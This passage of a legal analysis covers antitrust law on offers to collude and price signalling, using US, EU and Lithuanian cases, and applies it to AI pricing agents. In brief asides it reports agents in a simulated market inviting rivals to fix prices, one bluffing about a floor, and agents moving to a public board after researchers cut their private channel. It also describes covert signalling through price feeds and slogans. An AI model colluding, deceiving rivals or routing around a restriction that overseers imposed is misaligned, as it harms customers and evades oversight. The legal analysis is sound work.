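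For offers to collude, a simpler reply is that a law can be vague in borderline cases and still be clear in central ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce itself describes invitations to collude as "perhaps the clearest and most widely accepted example" of conduct that only section 5 forbids. The floor email also seems to meet Werden's narrow test, since a private request for a minimum price is anticompetitive on its face. The hint email contains no such request, so its sender would benefit much more from arguing that the law is vague.

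In a one-page policy statement in 2015, the FTC tied section 5 to consumer welfare and promised to weigh a practice's harms against its benefits. It withdrew the statement because it believed the statement had constrained its power to stop anticompetitive tactics (FTC, 2021). The 16-page replacement, issued in November 2022, covers "coercive" or "exploitative" conduct, among other things. The FTC said at the time that it would use its full authority against companies that do not compete on the merits.

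The 2022 statement was still in force in April 2026, although the Chamber doubts that the agency's current leaders agree with it. But those leaders may not want a weaker section 5. In September 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador set out what Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority* called an "ambitious vision" for using it.

For an unaccepted offer, it makes little difference whether the 2015 or the 2022 statement applies. The 2015 version covered acts that would break the Sherman Act "if allowed to mature or complete", which describes an unanswered floor email well, and the 2022 version lists invitations to collude by name. *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, may matter more. The Court held that judges should interpret ambiguous statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency, so if a company fought the FTC in court over an agent's email, the judge would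 decide independently what "unfair" means.

### Attempted monopolisation and the Crandall call

In February 1982, Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, spoke by phone with Howard Putnam, the president of Braniff. Both airlines had their hubs at Dallas-Fort Worth and were competing hard on fares and service. Crandall complained that they were pounding each other and neither was making any money. Putnam asked whether he had a suggestion. "Raise your goddamn fares twenty percent," Crandall told him. "I'll raise mine the next morning." When Putnam objected that they couldn't talk about pricing, Crandall said they could talk about anything they wanted. Putnam did not raise his fares, and he gave the government a tape of the call.

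The Department of Justice's *Complaint* (1983) accused Crandall and American of attempting to create a joint monopoly with Braniff. The trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that attempted monopolisation required an agreement and that asking someone to commit a crime was not an attempt.

The Fifth Circuit disagreed on both points. It found that the few state courts to consider whether a request could be an attempt before Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 had split evenly, so Congress could not have assumed that a request was never an attempt. The judges also distinguished Crandall's offer from a request to commit murder. Someone who agrees to commit a murder still has to carry it out, but if Putnam had said yes, the two airlines would have held monopoly power at that moment and the offence would have been complete.

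The government still has to prove that the defendant had a specific intent to gain the monopoly and that the attempt had a dangerous probability of success. The court assesses that probability based on the circumstances when the offer was made.

American and Braniff together carried more than 90% of passengers on non-stop flights between Dallas-Fort Worth and eight major cities, and more than 60% on flights to seven others. They accounted for 76% of boardings at the airport. Other airlines could not easily enter because the government had restricted landings there after the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike. The court also noted that each man arguably had the power to carry out the plan. An agent that controls its company's prices also has that power, but a chatbot that only answers customers' questions does not.

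The Fifth Circuit decided only that the government's allegations, if true, would break the law. The case then settled before any witness testified. The government had asked the court to bar Crandall from running an airline, or setting fares at one, for two years. The *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 1985) did not impose that ban, and neither defendant admitted anything. The judgment barred American from discussing fares with other airlines for five years, with exceptions such as setting a joint fare or moving passengers from a cancelled flight. For two years, Crandall had to make a written note of every conversation he had with a rival's managers about the industry within 48 hours, review it with a company lawyer and let the Department of Justice inspect it.

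The exceptions would be useful for agents too. A seller may have a good reason to discuss some prices with a competitor, for example when one vending machine operator sells spare stock to another. A flat ban on mentioning prices would stop this kind of legitimate trade.

The floor email is as explicit as Crandall's proposal, so its wording would probably satisfy the court. The hint email resembles the start of the call, before Putnam asked for a suggestion. If Crandall had hung up after complaining, Putnam would have had nothing to accept, so the court's point about the moment of acceptance would not have applied. The judges also said their ruling would not punish executives for ambiguous or "intemperate words". A sender of the hint email therefore has a good defence to a section 2 charge, even in a market that two firms dominate.

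### Could two small sellers monopolise a market?

The test does not depend on a company's size in dollars, so it can apply to companies smaller than American and Braniff. Nathan Zito ran a paving and asphalt business in Billings, Montana, that sealed cracks in highways. According to the Department of Justice's *Executive Pleads Guilty to Criminal Attempted Monopolization*, he approached a competitor in 2020 about a "strategic partnership". He proposed that his company would leave South Dakota and Nebraska to the competitor if the competitor stayed out of Montana and Wyoming. He also offered the competitor $100,000 to make up for lost business, and proposed a sham transaction to disguise the arrangement.

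Zito pleaded guilty to attempted monopolisation in October 2022. Steptoe's *The Zito Plea* (2022) describes the case as the Department of Justice's first win in a criminal monopolisation case in more than 40 years. He could have received ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. According to the National Law Review, he agreed to a fine of $27,000, about a quarter of what he had offered his competitor.

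A small business could monopolise this market because the market was also small. Paul Hastings' *Guilty Plea in Criminal Attempted Monopolization Case for Inviting Collusion* notes that Zito's firm was routinely one of only two bidders for crack-sealing projects in Wyoming. Without a competitor, a state would have had almost no other firm to hire. But because Zito pleaded guilty, prosecutors never had to prove at trial that highway crack sealing in two states was a separate market.

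The test is whether the two sellers together could control prices or shut out competitors. Two sellers with drinks machines usually couldn't, because most people who want a drink can walk to a shop. If nearby shops sell 300 bottles a day and the machines sell 100, an agreement between the two sellers covers only a quarter of the trade. A third seller could also install a machine and charge $1.60.

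In the worked example, though, all hundred buyers keep buying when the price rises from $1.51 to $2.15, a 42% increase. They must have no good alternative, so the two machines together control the price. The example assumes this for simplicity, but it could be true in a hospital at night or past security at a small airport, particularly if the landlord allows only two machines. A court might still refuse to treat one corridor as a market. If it accepted the corridor as a market, the floor email could support a section 2 charge against a business with only a few thousand dollars in the bank.

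The number of recipients also matters. When Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals, the four sellers together covered the whole simulated location. An offer to one rival out of ten would have fallen far short of a monopoly. If new sellers cannot easily enter, an agent that can email every competitor in a few seconds is more likely to meet the test than one that writes to only one.

### Wire fraud

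The wire fraud statute requires a plan to cheat someone, but no minimum market share. In June 1988, General Motors asked Ames Sintering and Deco-Grand to bid for a contract to make pressure plates for power steering systems. Ames had been supplying 40% of these parts and Deco-Grand 60%. On the day General Motors sent the requests, Jose Cornudella of Ames telephoned Keith Hale of Deco-Grand and proposed that they rig their bids so that each company would keep its share. Hale said he would think about it, then contacted the government. After more calls and a meeting, he turned Cornudella down on the morning the bids were due.

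Cornudella, his company and sales representative Patrick Dillon pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal. They argued that a mere proposal could not be a scheme to defraud, and that General Motors' money had never been at risk. The Sixth Circuit rejected both arguments in *United States of America v. Ames Sintering Co* (1990). The government had to show a scheme intended to deprive a victim of money or property, and the use of interstate communications to further it. It did not have to show that the scheme worked or that anyone lost money. It also did not help the defendants that Hale had never meant to take part.

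A serious objection to this use of the statute is that Congress left attempts out of section 1, and charging a refused price-fixing offer as fraud punishes an attempt anyway. The Sixth Circuit replied that the defendants faced fraud charges, not Sherman Act charges, and that the government had already prosecuted bid rigging this way. That is a fair answer for rigged bids, where the buyer asks for competing offers and gets bids that only appear to compete. It is weaker for ordinary price fixing, because a seller who posts a high price has not necessarily told the buyer anything false.

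For that reason, the floor email probably isn't wire fraud. A customer who sees $2.15 on a vending machine may be paying too much, but the machine's owner has made no claim about how it chose the price. The hint email is even less likely to be fraud.

The result could change if the same two sellers were bidding to supply an office canteen, and one seller's agent emailed the other's to suggest which of them should submit the losing bid. The office would be in General Motors' position, and the email could be the interstate communication that the statute requires. As more companies let agents prepare bids, this may become a more realistic danger than a price floor for soft drinks.

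The defendants in *Ames Sintering* also faced a conspiracy charge, because Cornudella and Dillon had pursued the plan together on behalf of their company. A company cannot conspire with its own employees under the Sherman Act, but it can under the general conspiracy statute. If a language model agent writes to a rival without being prompted, prosecutors have nobody inside the company who conspired with it.

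### Offers the sender does not mean

Some agents seem to have proposed price floors they did not intend to keep, and GPT-5.6 Sol priced below the floor it had proposed. Whether such a bluff is illegal depends on which law the government uses.

Under section 5, a bluff probably still counts as an invitation to collude. The rival reads the same words and learns the same price as it would from a sincere offer, and may raise its own price in response. A false promise to hold prices also has no more legitimate purpose than a sincere one. Peretz insisted that Alifraghis go first, which could have been honest caution or a plan to keep his own price low and take the customers. The FTC charged him for communicating that he was willing to raise prices, which he did in either case. The FTC defines an invitation as a message that the firm is "ready and willing" to coordinate. A bluffer could object that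 it was neither, but it told the rival that it was both, and a ban that excused bluffers would be easy to evade.

The bluffer has a better argument under Section 2, because the government must prove specific intent to monopolise. A seller who plans to undercut at $2.14 wants its rival's customers, not a shared monopoly. The Fifth Circuit held that it would not have helped Crandall if Putnam had never intended to agree, but it did not consider a sender who never intended to keep the agreement. A human executive would find it hard to prove that he had planned to cheat, though a company might find it easier if its agent had written down the plan before sending the email.

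Wire fraud could also apply with the rival as the victim. A seller who emails a rival a promise to hold a price, while planning to undercut the rival, has made a false promise to make money. But the rival would lose only potential customers, and a court might not accept those as its property. A rival that complained would also be admitting that it had tried to join a cartel.

### Who can bring a case

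Only the FTC can enforce section 5 because of how federal law defines the "antitrust laws." Anyone injured by a breach of those laws can sue for triple damages, but Congress left this part of section 5 out of the statutory list of them, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce explains.

Section 2 is on the list, so the federal government, states and private plaintiffs can all sue under it. States and private plaintiffs must still show that the violation harmed them. If the rival ignored the offer and the price stayed at $1.51, customers have no overcharge to recover. If the rival quietly followed and the price rose to $2.15, customers have a loss, but they would probably do better to argue that the two sellers had reached an agreement and sue under section 1. Only federal prosecutors can bring a wire fraud charge. Some states have their own unfair competition laws that let customers sue, though a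 customer would normally still need to show a loss.

In practice, the government depends heavily on the person who receives the offer to report it. Putnam handed over a tape, and Hale called the authorities on his own initiative. A human manager has reasons to report an offer, including fear of prosecution. An agent might report one if its instructions told it to, but if it only declines, the FTC has no complaint to investigate.

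## When does a public announcement or a price change count as an offer to collude?

A public announcement can count as an offer to collude if a seller publishes terms that only its competitors could use, such as a promise to hold a price as long as they match it, and has no other business reason to publish them. A price change with no accompanying statement is usually lawful, even when the seller hopes rivals will follow. The FTC is seeking an exception to that rule in a case against Amazon.

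Most public price information helps buyers. Someone who can see the prices at both machines will walk to the cheaper one, and an office that hears in May that drinks will cost more in June can stock up. New sellers need the information too, since they can't undercut a price they don't know. US courts are therefore reluctant to punish firms for reading and following one another's prices. *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (Chen, 2026) also cites the lack of an agreement and the risk of discouraging firms that compete hard but independently.

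But rivals read the same announcements, and some announcements help them much more than they help buyers. Conduct that makes coordination easier without being an agreement is called a facilitating practice. Such announcements are hard to judge because the same sentence can be useful to both buyers and rivals. If the announcement is "Drinks will cost $2.15 from Monday", the office can stock up before then, and the rival can use it to decide what to charge.

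### How airlines bargained through a fare database

In the late 1980s, US airlines sent their fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which they owned. ATP passed the fares on to the other airlines and to the computer systems that travel agents used. In December 1992 the government sued ATP and eight airlines under section 1, alleging that they had used ATP's fare database to fix prices. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) explains how the alleged price fixing worked.

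An airline could file a fare with a *first ticket date*, the future day on which it would supposedly go on sale, or a *last ticket date*, when it would supposedly end. Neither date bound the airline. It could also attach footnotes, which had codes such as "A" or "32", and use the same code on several routes to show that it wanted rivals to treat those fares as a package. According to the government, a typical negotiation went like this:

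1. An airline filed higher fares with a first ticket date in the future. Nobody could buy at those fares yet, so it lost no customers by proposing them.
2. A rival that agreed filed the same fares with the same date. A rival that wanted something different filed its own version.
3. The airlines postponed the date while they bargained, sometimes for weeks. A Continental employee explained that the new fares could be "delayed again and again" until everyone cooperated.
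4. If one airline held out, the others filed cheap fares on routes that mattered to it and offered to withdraw them in return for its agreement.
5. Once all the significant airlines had filed the same increase for the same date, fares went up together.

The airlines also used this method to get rid of discounts. In April 1989, American was offering low fares on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended the discount to all of its own flights on the route. American matched Delta, but with a last ticket date only a few days away, and refiled the discount for just two flights, to start later. It then filed the same low fares, with the same code and end date, between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs. A Delta employee called this "obvious retaliation". Delta cut its discount back to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their end date. Through fare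 filings alone, American had made Delta an offer, backed it with a threat and received an answer. Many travellers then paid up to $138 more for a round trip between Dallas and Chicago.

Ticket dates are hard to defend as a warning to passengers that a fare is about to change, because the dates were wrong 54% of the time. In 28% of cases, the fare was still on sale at least fifteen days after it should have ended. Travel agents' screens did not show the footnote codes. The government identified more than fifty agreements, and an economist estimated that one of them had cost passengers at least $11 million on 29 of the 400 routes it affected.

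No court tested this account, because the airlines settled without admitting anything. The decree against United and USAir took effect on 1 November 1993, and the other six airlines and ATP agreed to a very similar one in March 1994. It banned first ticket dates, duplicate or empty footnotes, and fares that an airline filed solely to send a message. One example was a fare that no rational passenger would buy, because a cheaper but otherwise identical fare was listed beside it. The airlines could still advertise the end of a sale, say in general terms that rising costs would push fares up, and consider rivals' published fares when setting their own.

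The government treated these exchanges as agreements because the airlines had responded to one another. If American had filed a future increase and the other airlines had ignored it, section 1 would not have applied, and the FTC would have had to rely on section 5.

### Why the FTC lost the *Ethyl* case

The FTC had already tried to use section 5 against facilitating practices that firms adopt on their own. The case concerned four makers of lead additives for petrol. The two largest, Du Pont and Ethyl, had about 72% of the market in 1974. Pertschuk (1983), in *Opinion of the Commission*, set out the theory that the companies had reduced competition without any agreement, through practices they followed "independently and in parallel fashion".

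Du Pont and Ethyl's contracts called for 30 days' notice of price increases, and the companies gave customers a few days more. They also promised each customer that no other customer would pay less, and quoted prices that included delivery. Each practice could help rivals coordinate. Early notice gives competitors time to match an increase before the company that announced it loses sales. The promise makes a discount to one customer expensive, because the seller must then give it to all of them. Prices that include delivery are easier to compare.

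In *E.I. du Pont De Nemours & Co. v. F.T.C.* (1984), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit threw out the FTC's order. The court said that if firms have no agreement, even a tacit one, the FTC needs at least some evidence of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent legitimate business reason for what the firm did.

The FTC had neither. Ethyl had adopted the practices before 1948, when it was the only producer and had nobody to coordinate with. Advance notice helped refiners plan their purchases, and the promise of equal treatment reassured small refiners that large ones such as Texaco would not get a better price. The producers also competed more than the FTC claimed. Nalco, one of the smaller producers, sold more than 80% of its output at a discount. When Du Pont announced an increase in August 1977, Ethyl responded with a smaller one,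 and Du Pont had to reduce its own.

The court was also unpersuaded by the FTC's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable announcements, which a company could not have guessed in advance. The agency accepted 30 days' notice and press announcements of price increases, but objected to giving customers a few extra days.

Judge Lumbard agreed that the FTC had failed to prove any substantial effect on competition, but he would have decided the case on that ground alone and left the wider test for another case. He thought a flexible judgment about facilitating practices might be appropriate under section 5, because a violation leads only to orders about future conduct, not to prison or triple damages.

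The FTC can meet the court's test by showing either anticompetitive intent or that the message had no legitimate use. The second option makes the test useful for messages from software, because it is available even if nobody can show what a company or its agent intended. Du Pont could say that its notices helped refiners plan, but a drinks seller whose agent published a promise to hold its price at $2.15 "as long as others do" would find it much harder to explain that condition.

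### Announcements as evidence of an agreement

An announcement can also help prove that firms have already agreed, which exposes them to liability under section 1 and to triple damages. In the 1970s, four western states sued a group of oil companies over petrol prices that repeatedly drifted down for three to eleven weeks, then jumped back to roughly their old level within one to four weeks. The jumps came when the companies withdrew the discounts they gave to service stations selling their brand. Most of the companies announced these withdrawals in press releases, sometimes in advance. Mobil, for example, announced on 26 March 1970 that its discounts would end on 30 March.

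A trial judge ruled for the companies without a trial, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on 22 June 1990 in *In re Coordinated Pretrial Proceedings in Petroleum Products Antitrust Litigation*. The appeals court accepted that the sawtooth pattern was not enough by itself to show an agreement, because companies that watch each other closely can produce it without one. The court reversed because of the press releases. When company officers were asked why they had issued them, almost all said that they wanted competitors to learn of the increase quickly and follow it.

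The news was of little use to anyone else. Drivers cared only about the price at the pump. The service stations heard about changes directly from their supplier, and their franchise contracts did not let them buy from another.

The announcements were valuable to the oil companies, though. Standard Oil found that when it led three of these increases, its sales fell by an average of more than 19% within a week. ARCO withdrew its discounts in January 1970 without telling the trade press, and the increase failed because competitors assumed that ARCO's stations were simply overcharging. Any unannounced price rise can be misread in this way. An internal ARCO memo recommended announcing the next attempt to the news media as early as the lawyers would allow.

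Some of the companies had previously exchanged this information by phone. After a 1969 Supreme Court decision made that risky, Mobil stopped contacting competitors directly and began posting detailed wholesale prices at all its plants. A Mobil official testified that the company had changed how it communicated but had not intended to change its business practices. Anthropic's pricing agents similarly switched to a public listings board when researchers cut off their private channel.

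The Ninth Circuit found only that a jury could reasonably infer an agreement among the oil companies. Baker warns in *The Petroleum Products Litigation Adds to the Debate and Doubt* that courts may call a single firm's innocent conduct a conspiracy if they demand too little evidence, but will let real conspiracies escape if they demand too much. The court addressed this problem by considering how much legitimate conduct its ruling might discourage. It saw almost none, since the companies had other ways to inform their own dealers.

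If the rival ignores the public notice, the sender mainly risks action by the FTC. If the rival raises its price to $2.15 the next day, customers can use the notice as evidence in a section 1 case.

### Statements to investors

Companies have good reasons to discuss prices with their shareholders, and competitors can listen in. The FTC brought cases in 2006 and 2010 over offers to collude that chief executives had made in such discussions.

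According to the FTC's *Valassis Communications, Inc.; Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2006), Valassis and News America were the only two US publishers of the coupon booklets that come with Sunday newspapers. In June 2001, Valassis raised its minimum price from $6.00 to $6.30 a page per thousand booklets. News America did not follow, and took some of Valassis's customers. Valassis responded by cutting prices, and by 2004 the price had fallen below $5.00.

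Valassis's next attempt was far more explicit. On 22 July 2004, its chief executive, Alan Schultz, opened a conference call with securities analysts by describing how the price war with News America could end. Valassis would stop trying to win back half the market. It would charge News America's customers at least $6.00 a page, more than 20% above the current price, while fighting to keep its own customers. Schultz also explained what would happen to customers the two companies shared, and said that four bids to News America's customers would expire on 1 August. Valassis would then look for "concrete evidence" that News America was doing the same. If it found none, the price war would resume.

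The FTC concluded that making an offer in public is not by itself a defence. Valassis had not given analysts this kind of detail before, and the analysts neither needed it nor reported it. The company knew that News America would be listening. The FTC added that a public offer might be more convincing than a private one, because securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about important facts. An agent's post on a shop page carries no such guarantee, so a rival has less reason to trust it.

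U-Haul, the largest US company renting trucks to consumers, combined private and public messages. The Los Angeles Times (2010) quotes a memo in which U-Haul's chairman, Edward Shoen, told managers to undercut their rival Budget or raise their rates, but in either case to "LET BUDGET KNOW". The FTC's *U-Haul International, Inc. and AMERCO; Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2010) describes how a regional manager in Tampa then phoned Budget branches, encouraged them to raise their rates, and reported to senior executives that they had. Even so, the FTC did not allege an agreement.

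On 7 February 2008, Shoen told investors that U-Haul had raised its rates and that competitors should do the same. He said that Budget had not yet matched the increase, and that U-Haul would wait a while longer before dropping its rates. He added that Budget did not have to match exactly, because a difference of 3% to 5% was acceptable. In the drinks example, this would be like a sender that charges $2.15 telling its rival that it could charge between about $2.04 and $2.09.

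Schultz had planned his remarks, but Shoen gave most of the detail after someone on the call asked about industry pricing. Answering a genuine question did not excuse what he said. An agent could make the same mistake when a customer asks in a public review why drinks have gone up. Replying "Our costs rose" is harmless, but replying "We'll go back to $1.51 next week if the machine next door doesn't match us" makes an offer to the machine next door, even though a customer asked the question.

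Both companies settled under section 5 without admitting that they had broken the law. Both orders let the company publish anything that securities law requires. In the U-Haul case, the FTC said it did not need to define a market, prove substantial harm or show that the sender had described the terms precisely. No court reviewed either case, so it is uncertain how well that broad claim would hold up under the *Ethyl* test. The FTC can more safely rely on Valassis, where the offer included a price, a start date and instructions for existing bids, which made it hard to mistake for anything else.

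A more recent case shows that the agency can also change its mind. In May 2024, while reviewing Exxon's purchase of the oil producer Pioneer, the FTC alleged that Pioneer's founder, Scott Sheffield, had sought to coordinate output with other oil producers. Sheffield denied colluding with OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Tosses Orders Against Exxon, Chevron Board Appointments* (2025). In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order that kept him off Exxon's board. Two commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, dissented, arguing that Exxon and Pioneer's combined share of the alleged world market was far too small to make coordination likely. The FTC set aside the order later that year.

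Ferguson later became chairman. Reuters' *Ex-Pioneer CEO cannot challenge order barring him from Exxon board, FTC says* (2025) reported on 15 July 2025 that the agency had rejected Sheffield's challenge on procedural grounds but would reconsider the order anyway. The agency set the order aside two days later. It said it did so because the original complaint had not pleaded any antitrust violation or alleged that the merger would harm competition, according to *FTC Reopens Consent Orders for Proposed Acquisitions from Exxon Mobil, Chevron* (Cloonan, 2025). That decision concerned a merger complaint and does not undo *Valassis* or *U-Haul*, but it makes the Sheffield allegations a poor precedent for treating an executive's remarks about output as an offer to collude.

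### Can a price be a signal by itself?

The FTC's claim against Amazon concerns a message that consists only of a price. According to *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026), the FTC alleges that Amazon built a tool called Project Nessie to predict whether other online shops would follow if Amazon raised a price. When Nessie predicted that they would, it raised the price automatically, and it kept the price up if they followed. The FTC says that Amazon used and developed the tool for about ten years, paused it at times to avoid detection, and made more than $1 billion in extra profit.

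The drinks example shows why such a prediction is valuable. Suppose both sellers charge $1.80 and earn $15 a day. If one raises its price to $2.15, it loses its $15 a day until the other follows. Each then earns $32.50 a day, a gain of $17.50 a day, or $525 if the higher price lasts 30 days. If the rival checks prices daily, the attempt costs $15 and is worth making when the chance that the rival will follow is above about 3%. If the rival checks only once a week, the attempt costs $105 and the chance has to be above 20%. A tool that identifies the products on which rivals will follow spares the seller the losses from failed attempts on the rest.

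In September 2024, the trial judge refused to dismiss the Nessie claim, in which the FTC did not allege that Nessie violated the Sherman Act. A law firm that Schwartz quotes called it the first claim based on section 5 alone that a federal court had upheld in more than 40 years. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling left for trial whether Nessie worked as the FTC says and whether it was unlawful.

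The first argument for Amazon is that these were real prices. Customers could refuse to pay them and shop elsewhere, whereas airline passengers could not yet buy the future fares they saw. Any sensible seller considers how rivals will react before it raises a price. A rule against considering rivals' reactions could apply to the petrol stations on Martha's Vineyard, where a court would have no easy remedy. Schwartz also notes a concern that the FTC's cases against pricing software could deter useful conduct, since the software helps prices respond quickly to changes in supply and demand.

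The FTC can reply that Nessie did more than take rivals into account. It alleges that the tool selected which prices to raise based on whether competitors would copy the increase, not on higher costs or demand. That would be evidence of an anticompetitive purpose, which the *Ethyl* court found missing. If the FTC can prove that Amazon paused the tool to avoid detection, that would suggest Amazon knew its use looked suspect. The remedy is also simpler than in the Martha's Vineyard case, because a court could order Amazon to stop using the tool without having to set any prices.

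Schwartz points out that many online sellers use repricers that copy a competitor's price. When enough rivals use them, prices can stay high whatever the price leader intended, and banning Nessie would not change that. Schwartz therefore proposes that sellers have a duty to make sure their own pricing software is not unreasonably easy to lead.

If the FTC wins, the ruling could apply to agents with far less data than Amazon has. An agent that writes in its notes "raised cola on Monday, next door matched by noon, try water next" is doing a small version of what the FTC alleges Amazon did. If the FTC loses, a seller could probably let an agent test prices this way as long as the agent makes no statements to accompany the price changes.

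### Four factors

Four considerations recur in these cases: whether the price is current or future, whether the seller attaches a condition, whether the seller gives details that buyers don't need, and whether it has a business reason for publishing them.

| Case | Price | Condition on rivals | Detail of little use to buyers | Business reason offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline Tariff Publishing | Mostly future | Implied by linking fares | Footnote codes | Warning passengers, but with unreliable dates | Settled |
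| *Ethyl* | Future | None | None | Helping refiners plan | FTC lost |
| *Petroleum Products* | Current or a few days ahead | None | Wholesale discounts | Openness with dealers, who already knew | Sent back for trial |
| Valassis | Future | Stop competing for our customers | Plans for shared customers and open bids | Informing investors | Settled |
| U-Haul | Current, with a threat to cut it | Follow our increase | Acceptable price gap | Informing investors | Settled |
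| Project Nessie | Current | None stated | None | Ordinary pricing | Claim survived a motion to dismiss |

Announcing a future price is suspicious because it lets a seller make a proposal to its rivals without losing sales while it waits for their answer. But advance notice alone does not make a seller liable. The companies in *Ethyl* gave customers more than a month's notice and won because those customers needed time to plan.

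A condition on a price increase is harder to justify. A buyer deciding whether to stock up needs to know the price and the date, and gains almost nothing from learning that the increase will last only if another seller joins in. Buyers might like to know that the price could fall again, and the seller could tell them that its prices may change without saying what a competitor has to do.

Detail matters mainly because it suggests who the intended audience is. On Valassis's call, only News America needed to hear about four specific bids, and Standard Oil's wholesale price lists were most useful to companies checking for secret discounts. But no case was decided on detail alone, and a long price list in which every customer can find something useful should be safe.

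### Applying the factors to an agent

In the public notice, the agent wrote that the seller will hold its price at $2.15 as long as others do. Buyers can use the price, but the condition is addressed to the rival, so the FTC could treat the notice much as it treated U-Haul's statement to investors. If the agent had written only "Drinks cost $2.15 from Monday", the notice would be close to those in *Ethyl* and probably lawful.

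That second version contains the same price and date as the hint email, but buyers can read it. Publishing a message can sometimes make it legally safer, because a seller that sends its plans only to a competitor can't claim to be helping customers. Publication won't help if customers have no use for the information, as happened with the oil companies.

The silent price rise is the safest of the four test messages. The price is current, buyers need to know it, and the seller risks losing them. It could be challenged only under the Nessie theory, which wouldn't cover an agent that raised its price because its supplier did. The price rise would be harder to defend if the agent made it for an hour every night, when nobody was buying, and then watched whether the rival copied it. The ATP decree banned the airlines from posting fares like this, which were technically on sale but no customer would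 realistically buy.

An agent can also put a proposal in text other than a sign on a vending machine. A simple repricer reads only the price in a competitor's listing, but a language model agent can also read the product description, replies to reviews and the seller's social media posts. A competitor could put a proposal in any of these. "Proud to support fair pricing on this street at $2.15" might look like ordinary advertising to a customer but give another agent a price to copy. This would be a difficult case for the FTC because the slogan contains no condition or request, but it would be easier if the agent had recorded that the slogan was meant for competitors.

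Machine-readable price feeds, the files that sellers supply to marketplaces and comparison sites, are the closest modern equivalent to ATP. A feed may include fields that customers never see, such as start dates and product codes. An agent could list a price for next Monday, see whether the rival's feed changes, and move the date if it doesn't. It could also put a competitor's name in a product code. The ATP decree also banned the airline version of this practice, putting letters that identify a rival in a fare code.

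Making a feed public would be a weak defence if only competitors' software read those fields. A sale's start date is different if the shop also advertises it, because customers can use it. Reading a rival's feed is not the problem either, since the decree let airlines consider any public information when they set their own fares. To limit the risk, a company could let its agent change current prices but require a person to approve future dates and any text that mentions competitors.

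## How do Europe and Australia treat a one-sided message, and what must the recipient do?

In the EU, a seller that reads a rival's plans, says nothing and keeps trading can be liable for a cartel along with the rival. In Australia, a court can penalise the sender for trying to start a cartel, even if every recipient refuses. Silence is therefore riskier for a recipient in the EU than in Australia, where a failed offer is riskier for the sender. A recipient in either place is safest if it refuses clearly, keeps its own prices out of the reply and does not do what the sender proposed.

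### Concerted practices

Article 101 bans both full agreements and concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing. Under the European Court of Justice's *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009), each firm must decide its own policy. It may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or what it expects them to do, but it may not have direct or indirect contact with them that reveals its plans or influences theirs, if the object or effect is to distort normal competition.

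To prove a concerted practice, an authority must show that firms concerted with each other, that they then acted on the market, and that the first caused the second. Causation would be very hard to prove because nobody can see what a manager was thinking when she set a price, so courts presume it. *Commission of the European Communities v Anic Partecipazioni SpA* (1999) concerned makers of the plastic polypropylene who had held secret meetings to set target prices and share out sales. The European Court of Justice held that if firms take part in such contacts and stay in the market, a court must presume that they use what they learned, unless they prove otherwise.

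The polypropylene meetings went on for years, but *T-Mobile* concerned a single meeting. On 13 June 2001, representatives of the five Dutch mobile networks discussed cutting the standard commission they paid to dealers, from about 1 September. The European Court of Justice held that one meeting can be enough when firms want to coordinate a single change, rejecting the networks' argument that no sensible firm would base its conduct on one meeting. An exchange that can remove uncertainty about the timing, extent and details of the change has an anticompetitive object, even if it does not directly concern consumer prices.

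The hint email removes that kind of uncertainty because it gives a price and a day. But the presumption in *Anic* and *T-Mobile* only links firms' contacts to their later conduct. Neither judgment settled whether a firm concerts with another merely by receiving its message.

### The *Eturas* notice

A Lithuanian case came much closer to that situation. The judgment in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* describes a booking system that travel agencies licensed from Eturas to sell holidays on their own websites. On 25 August 2009, the company's director emailed at least one agency a message headed "Vote", asking whether to cut online discounts from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the system's administrator sent at least two agencies a notice through its internal mailbox. The administrator wrote that Eturas would cap online discounts at 3%, which would help to "normalise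 the conditions of competition", and that any higher discount would fall to 3% automatically at 2 pm. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

One agency reported the cap to the Lithuanian Competition Council, which gave it immunity. The Council found that Eturas and 30 agencies had taken part in an anticompetitive practice, and imposed fines totalling 5 million litas. It reasoned that any agency that used the system without objecting could assume the others would observe the cap too. The agencies replied that Eturas had acted alone. Some said they had never read the notice because the system brought them so little business, and some had sold no holidays through it.

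The European Court of Justice ruled in January 2016 that sending the notice did not prove that the agencies knew about it. Because of the presumption of innocence, a national court needs other objective and consistent evidence before it can presume that an agency knew. The agency must then have a realistic chance to rebut that presumption, for example by proving that it did not receive the notice or opened it only later.

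If an agency did know about the message, a court could treat its silence as tacit assent and presume that it had taken part. The judges reasoned that a firm that goes along with an unlawful plan, without openly rejecting or reporting it, encourages others to continue it and makes it harder to discover.

The agency could still rebut this presumption by publicly distancing itself, reporting the plan to the authorities or producing other evidence, such as a record of systematically giving discounts above 3%. The agencies did not know who else had received the notice, so they did not have to object to every recipient. A clear and express objection to the system's administrator could be enough. Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court then had to apply the ruling to each agency, a task that Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017) calls "perhaps even harder".

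This is harsh on an agency that read the notice, found it annoying and kept using the only booking system available, without promising anyone anything. The judges' reasoning is convincing for a firm that benefits from the cap, but less so for one that sells a few holidays a year through the site and has no reason to study its notices.

US law is more lenient towards a silent recipient. In the barcode case, the FTC did not charge the third seller, which never answered. Under *Eturas*, a seller that had read the email and stayed in business might have had to explain why it had not objected. In the US hotel case, even if the hotels had known that their competitors used the same software, it would have made no difference, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Global Cartel Law Quarterly* (2025). But the facts in the hotel case were weaker than in *Eturas*, where the Lithuanian agencies had also received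 notice of a common cap.

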